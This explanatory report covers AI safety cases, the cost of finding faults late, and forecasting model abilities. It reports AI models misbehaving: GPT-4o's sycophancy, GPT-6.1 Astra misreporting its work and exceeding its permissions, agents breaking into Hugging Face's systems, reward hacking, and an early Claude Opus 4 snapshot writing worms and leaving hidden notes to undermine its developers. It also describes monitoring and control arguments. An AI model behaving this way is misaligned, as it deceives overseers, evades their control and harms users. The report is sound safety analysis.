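2. They turn a general requirement, such as noticing pedestrians in time to stop, into measurable ones for accuracy and for robustness to changes in light or weather.
3. They set requirements for the data, gather it, and keep a verification set away from the people training the network.
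4. They train candidate networks, record their choices and select one.
5. They check the selected network against the safety requirements, using the verification data and, where possible, mathematical analysis.
6. They install it in the car's system and test it there, including what the car does when the network makes a mistake.

At each stage, the engineers fill in an argument template with their own claims and evidence. If they can't support a claim, they return to an earlier stage. They can complete the first three stages before training the network, and a reviewer could reject the project at any of them, for instance because nobody has shown that the accuracy target would give the car enough time to stop.

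### Narrow components and general-purpose models

Both methods begin with a component that does one task. The pedestrian detector receives images from known cameras, people can label the right answers, and the rest of the car limits the effects of a wrong answer. A general-purpose model accepts almost any text, often has no single right answer, and may write a poem for one customer and control software for another. Its developer can't list all the conditions in which it must work, so nobody can tell whether the data represents them.

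Reviewers of ordinary aviation software can also read the traceability record backwards, from code to requirements, to find code that nobody asked for. This doesn't work for a language model, which acquires many abilities that nobody asked for and that have no separate code to find. These often include the abilities that worry safety researchers most, such as helping with a cyberattack.

EASA (2026) acknowledges that requirements derived from those of the whole system may not fully describe learned behaviour. In June 2026, the agency opened for comment a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. It still listed large language models among the "emerging technologies" for discussion at a conference that September. Even narrow components cause difficulty. Developers had no further guidance on how to define an operating domain, so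 *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, introduces a way to describe one in tables.

A company can avoid some of these problems by using a general model for a narrow purpose. If an airline uses one only to sort maintenance reports, gives it no other tools and has a person check the results, engineers can define the inputs, the correct answers and the consequences of a mistake. Their review would cover only the airline's system, so the developer of the underlying model would still have to consider everyone else who uses it.

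### Safety cases

A safety case can cover a wider range of systems because it doesn't prescribe a particular design or test. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that their products were safe by following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking through how its own system might fail. A safety case makes the company responsible for explaining why its system is safe, and reviewers start from the assumption that it isn't.

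Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components and sketch each one for an imaginary language model. The scope describes the model, its safeguards and who can use it. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model couldn't cause such an event even if it tried. The researchers break this ability down into specific dangerous skills. The evidence includes test results, red-teamers' reports and experts' views on how much skill would be too much. No test could directly measure a probability of one in ten million, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether the experts chose the right skills and limits. The researchers offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim it would be adequate.

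Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim, or goal, is at the top. Below it is a strategy, which explains how smaller goals together support the main one. Test results and other evidence go at the bottom. The diagram makes unsupported claims easier to spot. By 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

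A complete safety-case diagram can still be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record must be safe. Safety engineers call this kind of exercise "paper safety". Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

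### The 2026 critique

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. They object mainly to the timing. Most published safety cases for advanced AI concern the decision to deploy a finished model, and are based on tests having found nothing sufficiently dangerous. In their view, developers should start the case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. It should record, for example, what the developer did about weapons-related pretraining data, and whether managers considered the risks before choosing to build an architecture whose reasoning people can't read.

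The critics also find fault with the arguments in safety cases. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack but doesn't explain why that evidence is sufficient. Another paper considers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The critics ask whether a badly specified goal, which can cause harm on any scale, becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level, and who would decide. They also object to separate safety cases for each stage of development, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

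Their alternative starts with a list of hazards. The developer removes each hazard if possible, reduces it if not, and records any remaining risk for a named person to accept or reject. For weapons knowledge, they suggest examining the limits of data filtering, then training the model to refuse, then adding safeguards for the requests that still get through. British regulators similarly require companies to reduce a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

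This would give reviewers something to examine before training and make it harder to forget why the developer made a choice, but it wouldn't provide the missing calculation. A record that a developer filtered the data is evidence of care, but testing is still needed to find out whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The researchers' example is a basic diagram that draws on published research rather than a worked case for a real model. They also acknowledge that AI lacks the industry standards from which aviation and car engineers derive detailed requirements.

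Supporters of deployment-focused safety cases had answered part of this critique before it appeared. Buhl and colleagues used deployment as their main example, but said that a safety case could also inform a decision to begin training. They noted that some industries prepare one before developing a system and then keep it up to date. They argued that writing out the full argument helps people find weaknesses in it, and that a flexible method suits a technology that changes quickly. They also said that the method was at an early stage. OpenAI has since drawn up guidelines for safety cases about training.

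Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) shows why researchers focus on the finished model. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. The report proposes three arguments: that the model can't scheme, that it couldn't do serious harm by scheming, or that control measures would prevent the harm even if it tried. The first two are claims about a particular model's abilities, so a developer can't establish them from a plan. The third depends partly on containment, which engineers can start testing earlier. The report also allows for an argument that training is unlikely to produce scheming. Apollo Research calls the report an early step that lacks crucial details.

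The two positions are closer than the criticism suggests. GSN has a symbol for a goal that still needs support, so a developer could draft the safety case at the planning stage, fill in the parts about data, graders and containment, and mark every claim about the model's behaviour as unfinished. Reviewers could then approve the start of training, provided the developer had specified which tests would complete those claims and which results would stop the run.

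## Whether late discovery costs more

Weidinger and colleagues argued for early evaluation partly on the grounds that a fault costs more to fix the later someone finds it. This rule comes from studies of conventional software and spacecraft, and researchers now dispute how widely it holds even in those fields.

### Where the rule comes from

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, made the rule famous with a chart in his book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). The chart plots the relative cost of fixing a mistake against the project phase in which the team fixes it. The cost rose about a hundredfold before delivery in large projects, and much less in small ones. McConnell, in *Upstream Decisions, Downstream Costs*, cites a similar finding by Boehm and Philip Papaccio, that correcting an early mistake late in a project costs 50 to 200 times as much as correcting it soon after it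 was made.

The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier work. If a team changes one sentence in the requirements, it may also have to change hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the user manual.

Boehm's evidence was thinner than the rule's popularity suggests. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of the rule to his book and related papers. The book used data from large 1970s systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The individual data points are not public, and for two of the four sources it is unclear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money.

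*Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004), a study for NASA, gives some of the highest figures. The team used three methods, one of which involved a hypothetical project, to estimate the cost of fixing a mistake in the requirements of a system that combines hardware and software, such as a large spacecraft or a military aircraft. They estimated that a repair costing 1 unit while engineers are still writing the requirements would cost 21 to 78 units during integration and testing, and from 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation.

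Part of the cost escalation may be specific to hardware. If engineers discover after building a satellite that its antenna is the wrong size, they have to take the satellite apart, and after launch they may not be able to reach it. The study's supporting literature was also weak. Of the nine earlier sets of figures it listed, Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's came from real projects. Four were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and another gave no source.

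### A test on 171 software projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the rule on 171 projects that companies in several countries completed between 2006 and 2014. The projects included banking systems, online shops and software for medical devices. The programmers logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phases in which they made and removed each mistake. The researchers estimated how long a repair took by dividing the time spent on a review or test by the number of mistakes it removed.

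Their results for mistakes in requirements look very different from NASA's:

| When the team fixed the mistake | NASA's estimate of relative cost | Relative median time in the 171 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 1 (13 minutes) |
| Design | 3–8 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Building or coding | 7–16 | 0.8–1.0 |
| Integration and system testing | 21–78 | 1.8–2.5 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 | No data |

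Across all types of mistake, the largest increase in median time was threefold, from 8 to 24 minutes, for planning mistakes that the programmers didn't find until they tested individual pieces of code. This was the only increase that passed the researchers' statistical tests. Their way of measuring should, if anything, have made late repairs look slower, because a long test that finds few mistakes adds a lot of time per mistake.

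The study's data stop before delivery. This is an important gap, because NASA's estimates are highest after delivery, and IBM and Toshiba engineers reported that repairs at that stage cost more than 100 times as much as early ones. Menzies and colleagues reply that earlier studies had found steep increases before delivery too, and theirs found none. This is a fair answer to Boehm's chart, but it can't show how much repairs cost once customers depend on a product.

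The projects were also small, typically about six people working for two months. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method that emphasises planning and frequent review, and two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed it. The teams removed 44% of their mistakes before they began coding, so the method may have prevented the late surprises that Boehm described. The researchers also didn't separate serious mistakes from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were to documentation.

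The researchers conclude only that the rule doesn't always hold. Modern tools make code easier to reorganise than it was in the days of punched cards, and companies can now update online software continuously. They accept that the rule may still apply to choices that everything else depends on, such as the basic design of an aircraft carrier, even if programmers can keep revising its radar display software.

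### What an AI developer has to repeat

Post-training starts from the base model, so a developer that replaces the base model must repeat the post-training and most of the tests. This work is mainly computing, so its cost depends more on chips and time than on programmers' hours.

Pretraining is by far the most expensive part to repeat. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* quotes a company vice-president as saying OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most of the computing, to train GPT‑6 Astra. If a developer rented 100,000 chips for $2 an hour each and pretrained a model for 60 days (both figures are invented), the run would cost $4.8 million a day, or $288 million in total.

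If a batch of bad data enters on day 20 and a checkpoint test reveals the problem on day 25, the developer can return to the day-20 checkpoint and repeat five days of training for $24 million. If nobody notices until day 60, the developer has to repeat 40 days for $192 million. The cost grows in proportion to the training done since the fault entered, not exponentially. Finding the bad data before the run began would save the most, because the developer would only have to filter the data again.

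Faults that enter later in training take less retraining to remove. K2-Horizon's mid-training used about an eighth as many tokens as its pretraining, and its post-training runs took less than two weeks. A developer that finds a faulty grader just before release can fix it and train again from the same base model, which loses days or weeks of work but keeps the pretraining.

Developers can sometimes fix a fault without retraining the model. They can patch the system with a new filter or a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. They can also roll back, returning users to an earlier version. Either fix may take only hours or days, so a fault discovered after release can be cheaper to repair than one discovered halfway through pretraining. In conventional software, rolling back rarely fixes a mistake in the original requirements, because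 earlier versions usually contain it too.

Patches and rollbacks, the cheaper options, have limits. A patch leaves the fault in the weights, so a user may find another way to trigger it. A rollback needs an acceptable earlier version and does not work once the weights are public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the problem with public weights as a reason for postponing an open model, according to Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*.

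Retraining also requires the developer to know what to change. Programmers can often trace a wrong total on an invoice to a particular line of code, but a model's habit of misreporting its work might come from its pretraining data, its example answers, a grader or a combination of these. The developer may have to train several versions to find the cause, and in that case the search accounts for most of the cost.

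### Rolling back GPT‑4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company missed the fault and how quickly it reversed the update.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new reinforcement learning (RL) reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because people often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them.

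The combined model then went through the usual checks before release. It did well in most automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released it.

OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. It started the release on Thursday, April 24, completed it on Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This removed any improvements the update contained, but it gave users a better model without any retraining.

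The harm to users is much harder to estimate. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Nobody knows how many received harmful encouragement in those few days or acted on it. A rollback can prevent further harm without undoing the decisions people have already made on bad advice.

An earlier check would have helped only if it had tested the right thing, because OpenAI had already tested the changes separately and the fault seems to have come from combining them. The most useful addition would have been a sycophancy test on the combined model, late in post-training but before release. OpenAI has since added such tests to its release process and says it will treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is partly a matter of judgement.

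### Shelving GPT‑6.1 Astra

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT‑6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in late September after internal tests found faults. The model was less honest than GPT‑6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, sometimes using outside tools or services when that might be unsafe.

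OpenAI is keeping the base model, which was the most expensive part of the work. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it will use that model for future versions of GPT‑6, look for the cause of the problems, and use RL to reward the right behaviour. The company therefore loses some post-training, the planned release date and the income that an October launch might have brought. It has not said how much these losses will cost.

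The blogger thezvi thought the company could skip this release without losing much, because GPT‑6 Astra was less than a month old. When a company releases models this often, customers can keep using a recent one while the company fixes the next. A company whose current model was a year old would probably find the same decision much harder, especially if a competitor had just released a better model.

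Another round of RL may not be a simple fix. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks instead of stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is difficult to make an agent persist through obstacles and also stay within its permissions. Training that rewards persistence too strongly may lead the agent to ignore a restriction, while too much reward for caution may make it give up on ordinary work. OpenAI may need several attempts to get the balance right.

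Tests on checkpoints during RL might have revealed the trend sooner and saved some of that training. How much they would have saved depends on when the behaviour appeared, which OpenAI has not said. Its plan will work only if more RL can correct the fault and the correction lasts. If the cause is in the base model, the repair could cost far more.

### The pause in August 2026

Faults in the training environment can also be expensive. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI later reported that it had kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer and restarted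 it on August 28.

OpenAI used the pause to strengthen the barriers around its training systems and monitor more of what its models did there. It isolated programs that run code written by a model, restricted their internet access and removed shared services that an agent might attack. Some training and testing of Astra could continue under the new rules, but many jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to safer systems.

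OpenAI would have had to pay for much of this engineering even if it had planned the barriers from the start. Doing it late added disruption, because engineers had to check the existing jobs one at a time while researchers waited. OpenAI also had to pay for an investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives outside experts' estimate that the computing alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

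Smaller training runs and other research continued, so OpenAI could use at least some of its chips for something else. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended preparing for interruptions in this way. The disruption would have been worse if every chip had stood idle. At the invented rent of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost about $67 million over two weeks.

### What the checks cost

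The new monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers, meaning the computing a model uses to produce text and actions. If monitored activity accounted for a quarter of a developer's total computing, the monitoring would add about 5% to that total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't charge customers for the monitoring.

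The expense would be greater if OpenAI examined everything equally closely. Small classifiers first check the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. For the most serious alerts, staff from three teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A false alarm therefore takes up staff time and sometimes interrupts a training run.

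A set of safety evaluations needs much less computing than pretraining because it covers only a sample of behaviour. Developers rarely publish how much computing their evaluations use, but a rough estimate is possible. Generating a token takes about a third as many arithmetic operations as training on one. If a developer gives a model 100,000 test tasks and the model produces 50,000 tokens on each, it generates 5 billion tokens in all. For a model pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, as the largest K2-Horizon model was, these tests would need about 0.01% as many operations as the pretraining.

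The tests could cost more than estimated, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training and agents may have to reread long files. Even at ten times the estimated cost, running the tests on 20 checkpoints would add about 2% to the cost of pretraining. The size of this test set is invented, and a developer might need a much larger one to find rare behaviour, but computing is unlikely to be the main obstacle to testing a few checkpoints.

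Evaluations also need people, who are harder to find than chips. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable, gives an example of a slow evaluation. Non-experts carry out harmless tasks that require some of the skills involved in making a chemical or biological weapon, and researchers compare those who have the model's help with those who don't. A developer could hardly repeat such a study on every checkpoint, and thorough elicitation is also slow.

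METR's template starts with cheap tests, many of them existing question sets, with thresholds low enough to give early warning. A model that crosses a threshold gets a fuller evaluation. The developer repeats the full process at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with at least four times as much effective computing as the last one it evaluated. Effective computing also counts improvements in training methods. The template doesn't give prices, but it reserves the expensive work for the models most likely to need it.

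Early checks can also delay training, although a developer can avoid this by copying a checkpoint and testing it on separate machines while the run continues. If the tests take five days and reveal a serious fault, the developer may have to discard the training done in the meantime. Pausing until the results arrive avoids that risk but delays every run, including those with no serious fault.

### When an early check pays

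These costs can be combined in a simple formula. Suppose a developer already plans to test the finished model and is deciding whether to add an earlier check. The table defines each term in the formula and gives it an invented value, with costs in any unit, such as millions of dollars.

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model has a particular fault | 0.2 |
| dE | Chance that the early check finds the fault if it is there | 0.4 |
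| dL | Share of the faults found by the early check that late tests would also have found | 0.8 |
| rE | Cost of repairing the fault early | 5 |
| rL | Cost of repairing it late | 20 |
| H | Harm if the developer misses the fault altogether | 200 |
| cE | Cost of running the early check | 1 |
| f | Chance of a false alarm when there is no fault | 0.1 |
| A | Cost of a false alarm | 5 |

The early check helps only when the fault exists and the check finds it, which happens with probability p·dE. Without the check, late tests would have found a share dL of these faults, at a repair cost of rL each, and missed the rest, at a cost of H each. For each fault found early, the developer therefore avoids an expected cost of dL·rL + (1−dL)·H but pays rE for the early repair.

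It also pays cE whether or not there is a fault. If there is none, which has probability 1−p, it may still face a false alarm, at an average cost of f·A. The early check is worth adding if:

**p·dE·[dL·rL + (1−dL)·H − rE] > cE + (1−p)·f·A**

With the invented values, leaving the flaw to the late tests would have an expected cost of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 200, or 56. Repairing it early would cost 5, saving 51. The check has an 8% chance of producing this saving, so it is worth 4.08 on average. It costs 1 to run and 0.4 in expected false alarms, or 1.4 in total, so the developer should add it.

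If a late repair costs only 1, because the developer can roll the model back, and a missed fault does harm of 20, the expression in brackets becomes 0.8 + 4 − 5, or −0.2. Early repair would then cost more than leaving the fault to the late tests, so the check wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were free. If early repair also cost 1, the average saving would be about 0.3, which is still less than the cost of the check.

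Changing one value at a time in the first example shows which terms matter most:

| Change to the first example | Average saving | Average cost | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.08 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Late repair costs the same as early repair (rL = 5) | 3.12 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Late tests find all of these faults (dL = 1) | 1.20 | 1.40 | No |
| The fault is less likely (p = 0.05) | 1.02 | 1.48 | No |
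| A missed fault does less harm (H = 20) | 1.20 | 1.40 | No |

In the second row, the early check is worth its cost even though delay doesn't make repairs more expensive. Most of its value comes from catching faults that the late tests would have missed. Early checks could therefore be worthwhile even if Boehm's rule is wrong for AI. The rule could also hold without making an early check worthwhile. In the third row, a late repair costs four times as much as an early one, but the late tests are so good that the early check isn't worth its cost.

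The last row matters for regulation because much of H may fall on other people. If a missed fault does harm of 200 but the company bears only 20 of it through lost customers, fines and lawsuits, the check is worthwhile for society but not for the company. A law that made the company pay for more of the harm, or required the check, would correct this.

A developer can usually use its own records to estimate how much it costs to run a check, repeat a stage of training or roll back a model. It can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the check on models it has already investigated thoroughly, though a more capable model might behave differently.

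The other terms are much less certain. The developer doesn't know p for a new kind of model, and H may range from some annoyed customers to many deaths. The early detection rate, dE, depends on whether a checkpoint already shows the fault that the finished model will have. The late detection rate, dL, is especially easy to overestimate, because a developer's records contain only the faults that someone eventually found. In the first example, if the late tests found 60% of these faults rather than 80%, the average saving would rise from 4.08 to 6.96.

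## Whether early results predict the finished model

An early check can find a fault only if the early version of the model already has it. A developer that tests a small model, a checkpoint or a base model is using it to predict how the finished model will behave. Researchers know much more about how models change as they get larger than about how post-training changes them, so predictions from a small model to a larger one have better support than predictions from a base model to a post-trained one.

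### From a small model to a large one

Developers usually forecast a large model's performance by training several small ones and extending the trend. The most dependable trend is in the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. Loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as developers use more computing power. But a tester can't determine from the loss alone whether a model can write working malware. Many forecasts therefore have two stages. The developer predicts the loss from the planned amount of computing power, then uses the small models to estimate the test score that goes with that loss.

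The second stage often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, fell as models improved, changed direction, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The results also depended on the details of the experiment. Two research groups used CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, but their setups differed in the number of answer options and in other ways. One group's scores followed a clean trend, while the other's went both up and down.

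Researchers at Apple had more success by leaving out the loss and forecasting scores directly from computing. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights and tested them on 12 well-known benchmarks, including general knowledge, mathematics and coding. They fitted this formula to each one:

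**−log(Q) = A / C^α**

Q is the model's accuracy, adjusted for lucky guesses, C is the computing used in training, and A and α are constants for that benchmark. If quadrupling the computing raises accuracy from 40% to 50%, the formula predicts that quadrupling it again will raise accuracy to about 59%. The researchers then forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing as any model they had used to fit the formula. The forecasts were off by 2 percentage points on average. The largest average error on any benchmark was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

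The two results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues chose popular benchmarks and, for these forecasts, kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed. Lourie and colleagues looked for one simple kind of trend across a wider range of tasks, so a task that failed their test might still follow some other formula. In practice, however, developers rarely keep everything fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities only if their pretraining data has the same make-up. The K2 Team switched to a new data mixture partway through its largest run, and such a change can make forecasts from earlier small models less reliable.

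When fitting their formula, Krajewski and colleagues left out scores less than 5 points above guessing because such low scores varied too much. The 2-point average error therefore applies to skills that small models already have to some degree. A tester looking for the first signs of a dangerous skill may have only low scores to work with. If every small model fails at every attempt to break into a test network, for example, the tester has no trend to extend.

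### Sudden gains in ability

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of "emergent" abilities, which they defined as abilities that are absent from smaller models but present in larger ones, and so could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' results. For example, GPT‑3, an early OpenAI model, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until it reached 13 billion weights.

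Another of their examples shows how a forecast can go wrong. GPT‑3, even with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing on a test of what words mean in context. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be responsible. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later passed the test without the proposed redesign. A safety reviewer who had relied on the GPT‑3 result would have wrongly concluded that this kind of model couldn't learn the skill.

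Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that a jump can come from the way researchers score the test. Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer and a model gets credit only if all ten digits are right. The table shows five imaginary models, from smallest to largest, and assumes that a mistake in one digit doesn't affect the others:

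| Model | Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

Each model makes one fewer mistake than the last, but the exact-match score in the last column stays near zero for the first three models and then climbs steeply, because it is the digit accuracy raised to the tenth power. On a test of 100 questions, model A would most likely get none right, and a tester might conclude that it had no ability.

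Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT‑3's arithmetic. When they measured how far each answer was from the right one, instead of requiring an exact match, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance. They also examined a list of emergent abilities another researcher had compiled from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the cases appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives no credit unless the model's top choice is correct.

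Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, and on six tasks they found that the loss improved even while the models' scores stayed near chance. They didn't think this fully explained the sudden jumps in scores, because many of their examples were classification tasks with no long answer to get exactly right. The loss also didn't let them predict how large a model had to be before its score rose sharply.

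For safety, the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters. If an attacker must complete all ten steps of a cyberattack, a model that usually fails at one step may do little damage, and a slightly better model may do a lot. A developer that knows the steps can test each one separately and notice that the model is getting close to completing them all. This won't work if nobody has identified the steps, or if the model learns one of them suddenly.

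Later research suggests that some abilities do arrive suddenly. Barez and colleagues collect examples of sharp changes in continuous measures, which all-or-nothing scoring can't explain. One measure compares how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, to see how much the model benefits from the additional text. In one set of models, this benefit grew abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The overall loss showed only a small bump, perhaps because it averages over many skills. If a model learns each skill suddenly but at a different time, the average can still fall smoothly.

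*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumped at the same point in the training of small models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models gain some abilities once their pretraining loss falls below a certain level, whichever scoring rule researchers use. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, a smooth average can hide sudden changes in individual models. When researchers repeat a training run from different random starting points, some of the resulting models may have the ability while others lack it, so the average over many runs rises gradually even if no single model does.

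Scoring rules therefore account for many of the reported jumps, but probably not all. Developers can avoid the false jumps by using continuous measures and larger tests. A smooth fall in overall loss doesn't rule out a sudden gain in a dangerous skill.

Training small models directly on a task can give an earlier warning. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which this made an ability appear in less capable models than usual. The researchers measured how the effect grew with the amount of task-specific training, then used small models to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing. The method needs training examples for the skill, so somebody has to suspect the danger first. A tenfold increase in computing would also be well outside the range the researchers tested.

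### From an early checkpoint to a later one

A checkpoint has the same design as the finished model and has learned from some of the same data, so a developer can plot the scores of successive checkpoints and extend the curve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to predict later scores, using public checkpoints from many models. On 66 tasks, its accuracy predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. It also worked on model families not in its training data.

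A developer that has trained a similar model before can use the earlier run to estimate roughly when the new model will gain particular abilities. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models trained from different random starting points generally gain abilities at similar stages. A few runs differed substantially, so an estimate based on a single run may be wrong.

Forecasts of bad behaviour are rarer. In a 2026 study that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers used records of post-training to predict reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well with the grader while its work gets worse for users. The records covered how uncertain the grader was, how far the model's behaviour had moved from where it started, and how varied its answers were. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, the method would rate the first as riskier about 82% of the time. That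 is accurate enough to help a developer decide which checkpoints to examine first, but not to justify skipping the others.

Forecasters also have to choose which kind of mistake to avoid. Researchers who tried to predict which passages a model would memorise argued that missing one was worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm wastes a trial run that takes little compute, whereas a miss means the developer trains an entire model that leaks the passage.

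Extending a curve works only if training continues in much the same way. On the command-line test, for example, the largest K2-Horizon model gained about 8 points from reinforcement learning and merging, then 24 from a final round of fine-tuning. Extending the curve before that last round would have badly underestimated the final score. If a developer plans to change its training method, its forecast will probably be least reliable at that point.

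Abilities can also weaken as training goes on. When Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, some did better on tests related to weapons and others on tests of cyberattacks or autonomous work. Anthropic reported every snapshot's scores to the executives and directors overseeing the decision on safeguards. A dangerous ability could therefore count against the model even if the final version no longer showed it. This cautious rule treats a high early score as evidence of what the model might do with better elicitation or a little more training. It may lead to stricter safeguards than the final model needs.

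### From a base model to an assistant

To predict what an assistant will be able to do, testers can give the base model worked examples or fine-tune it briefly, then measure how well it does. They can also look at what earlier assistants achieved after a similar amount of pretraining. The second method gives only a rough estimate. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training often brings out abilities a base model already has, so models pretrained with similar amounts of computing can end up with very different scores.

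According to earlier work that the same paper cites, fine-tuning every model on the test task before comparing them can make the results look more predictable. This is a reason to do some fine-tuning on a dangerous task before judging a base model's potential to perform it.

These forecasts are more useful as warnings than as reassurance. If a base model can find serious software flaws when given a few worked examples, the assistant made from it probably can too, at least if someone removes its refusals. If the base model fails, post-training might still teach it to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes.

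Predicting an assistant's habits is even harder. A base model has no settled tendency to flatter users or ask permission before it acts. Post-training creates much of that behaviour, and can turn the same base model into a careful assistant or a reckless one. OpenAI's plan to reuse the base model of the shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra depends on this. Some researchers look for early signs of such habits in a model's internal activity, but Barez and colleagues consider the forecasting of safety-relevant changes underdeveloped.

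### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for deception and sabotage. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) quotes Apollo's notes, which describe the model trying to write self-propagating worms, fabricating legal documents and leaving hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo said the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally.

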